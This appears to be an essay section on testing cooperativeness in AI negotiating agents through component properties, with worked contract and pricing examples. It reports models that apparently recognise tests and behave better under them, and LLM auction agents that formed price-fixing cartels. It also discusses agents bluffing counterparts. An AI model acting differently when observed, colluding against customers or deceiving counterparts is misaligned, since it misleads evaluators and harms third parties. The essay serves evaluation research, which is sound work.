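The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes breaking cooperation into component properties and testing those instead of relying on whole games. Simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma are easy to score, but they are unlike real negotiations and models' training data contains a great deal about them. Complicated games are more realistic but make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Small changes in wording can also change what a model does, even when the payoffs stay the same.

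The proposal lists more than twenty properties. Some concern motives, such as altruism and spite. Others concern communication, such as whether an agent deceives, threatens, or keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off. Another is actively looking for Pareto improvements. Researchers would need to establish how much of a property an agent has and how that property affects results when agents interact.

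Tests for three of these properties could use the computing contract.

| Property | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for Pareto improvements | B hints that it likes the northern site, and A receives a draft without it. Does A suggest adding it? | Ask A directly whether B would like the site |
| Keeping commitments | A promised a long term in return for fast delivery, which has already happened. Cancelling would gain its principal 10. Does A cancel? | Vary the gain from 1 to 50 |
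| Honesty | B asks whether A has a quote from another supplier, and A has none. Does A admit it? | Give A a good quote, so that the truth helps it |

The comparisons separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do. If A knows that B would like the northern site but never mentions it, better reasoning won't fix the problem. But we can't judge A's willingness to help from its silence if it doesn't realise that B would like the site. Varying the gain from cancelling shows how large the gain must be before A breaks its word, which is more useful than a pass or a fail.

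The proposal has several possible weaknesses. Its results may depend heavily on how researchers define each property, and leaving out an important one could make the rest misleading. The properties also overlap, since an agent can hardly make its promises credible without some idea of what its counterpart believes. Current models tend to be helpful largely because they are trained to be helpful and harmless, so their helpfulness may be a poor guide to how future agents trained for other purposes will behave. An agent may also seem cooperative only because it isn't good at pursuing its own goals. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found some support for this worry in 2025, when reasoning models cooperated less in economic games than similar models that answered directly. The foundation therefore still sees a role for simulating whole negotiations to check predictions made from the component tests.

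Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A negotiation with a table of points and a fictional company is easy to recognise as a test. A component test can be easier to disguise, because a broken promise or an unhelpful silence can fit into an ordinary exchange of emails. Evaluators could run each test in an obvious and a realistic form and compare the results. A large difference would suggest that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but a small one wouldn't rule this out, because the model might have recognised both forms.

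### People outside the deal

The measures so far include only the bargaining parties' payoffs. Suppose two sellers can each make a product for $20 per unit, and customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. If the sellers compete, the price falls to $20 and they make no profit. If they agree to charge $60, they sell 40 units and share a profit of $1,600.

| | Price $20 | Price $60 | Change |
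|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | $0 | $1,600 | +$1,600 |
| Customers' gain | $3,200 | $800 | −$2,400 |
| Total | $3,200 | $2,400 | −$800 |

This deal is excellent for the two sellers because it is Pareto-efficient and they evenly split the largest joint surplus available to them. They may also have been honest with each other throughout. Under Salomone-Sehr's conditions, the deal would count as cooperation, since the sellers coordinate freely and neither takes advantage of the other. If we add the customers to the group and treat the sellers as one player, the deal is a clear defection.

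Language models seem capable of making such deals. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes simulated auctions with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds of trading. All the models tested formed cartels over the messaging channel, agreed on minimum prices and enforced them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* lists collusion among the failures that agents can produce even when each acts rationally for its own user. Several properties that make agents good partners also make them good cartel members. For example, a seller that keeps its promises even at a cost to itself won't secretly undercut the agreed price.

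Evaluators should therefore ask who else a deal affects. In the computing contract, the choice of site is a compatible issue that both agents should have noticed, since the northern site benefits each firm by 10. But if the extra load on the local grid leaves nearby residents worse off by 25, choosing that site is a bad idea. Not every loss to an outsider should count as harm, though. When the buyer signs with this supplier, a rival loses a sale, and hardly anyone thinks the rival had a right to it. Comparing everyone's total benefit with and without the agreement handles both cases fairly well. The residents' loss exceeds the firms' combined gain of 20, while switching to a better supplier usually raises the total. However, someone still has to estimate losses for people who took no part in the talks, and an AI agent may have no information about them.

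### Loyalty to the principal

A developer has to decide how much weight an agent should give the other side's surplus within a deal. Suppose A maximises its principal's surplus plus w times the supplier's. Any w between 0.2 and 3 makes A prefer (80, 60) to the other efficient packages, as with the rescaled totals earlier. If w is 0.5, A gives up a dollar only when the supplier gains more than two, so it never simply hands over money.

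A fixed weight gives the other side a reason to exaggerate, though. If B claims that fast delivery would cost the supplier 200 instead of 20, an A with w at 0.5 compares its own gain of 60 with half of 200, which is 100, and drops the request. The buyer loses 60 and the supplier gains only 20, so giving weight to the supplier's interests has made the outcome worse. The buyer may also never have agreed to the weight. Someone who hires an agent normally expects it to be on their side, so a developer that builds in such a weight should at least tell its customers.

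An agent is harder to exploit if its conduct is limited by rules than if its objective gives weight to the other side's gains. Lawyers already work under such rules, which may explain why Anthropic reportedly consulted law firms. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help that side. In 1986 the association's ethics committee added that if the other side accidentally leaves an agreed term out of the final contract, a lawyer who notices should tell them, and doesn't need the client's permission to do so.

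The rules allow some bluffing. Their official commentary says that negotiators don't ordinarily take statements about what a client would accept as statements of material fact. A lawyer whose client would pay $80,000 can therefore usually say that $60,000 is the limit without breaking the rules, while inventing a rival quote would be much more likely to break them. The exception makes some sense between professionals who all discount such claims, but it is a poor model for an AI agent that bargains with the public, because many people will believe what it says.

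Being honest or generous can still put a principal at a disadvantage if the other side isn't. In 1994 Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin suggested that lawyers can help clients avoid this problem. Hiring a lawyer who has a reputation for cooperating, and wants to keep it, shows that the client intends to cooperate, so the other side can safely do the same. A widely used AI model's reputation affects far more negotiations than any lawyer's. But a counterpart has little reason to rely on that reputation if customers can privately instruct the model to bluff, so the developer would have to refuse some of those instructions and accept losing customers who want a ruthless agent.
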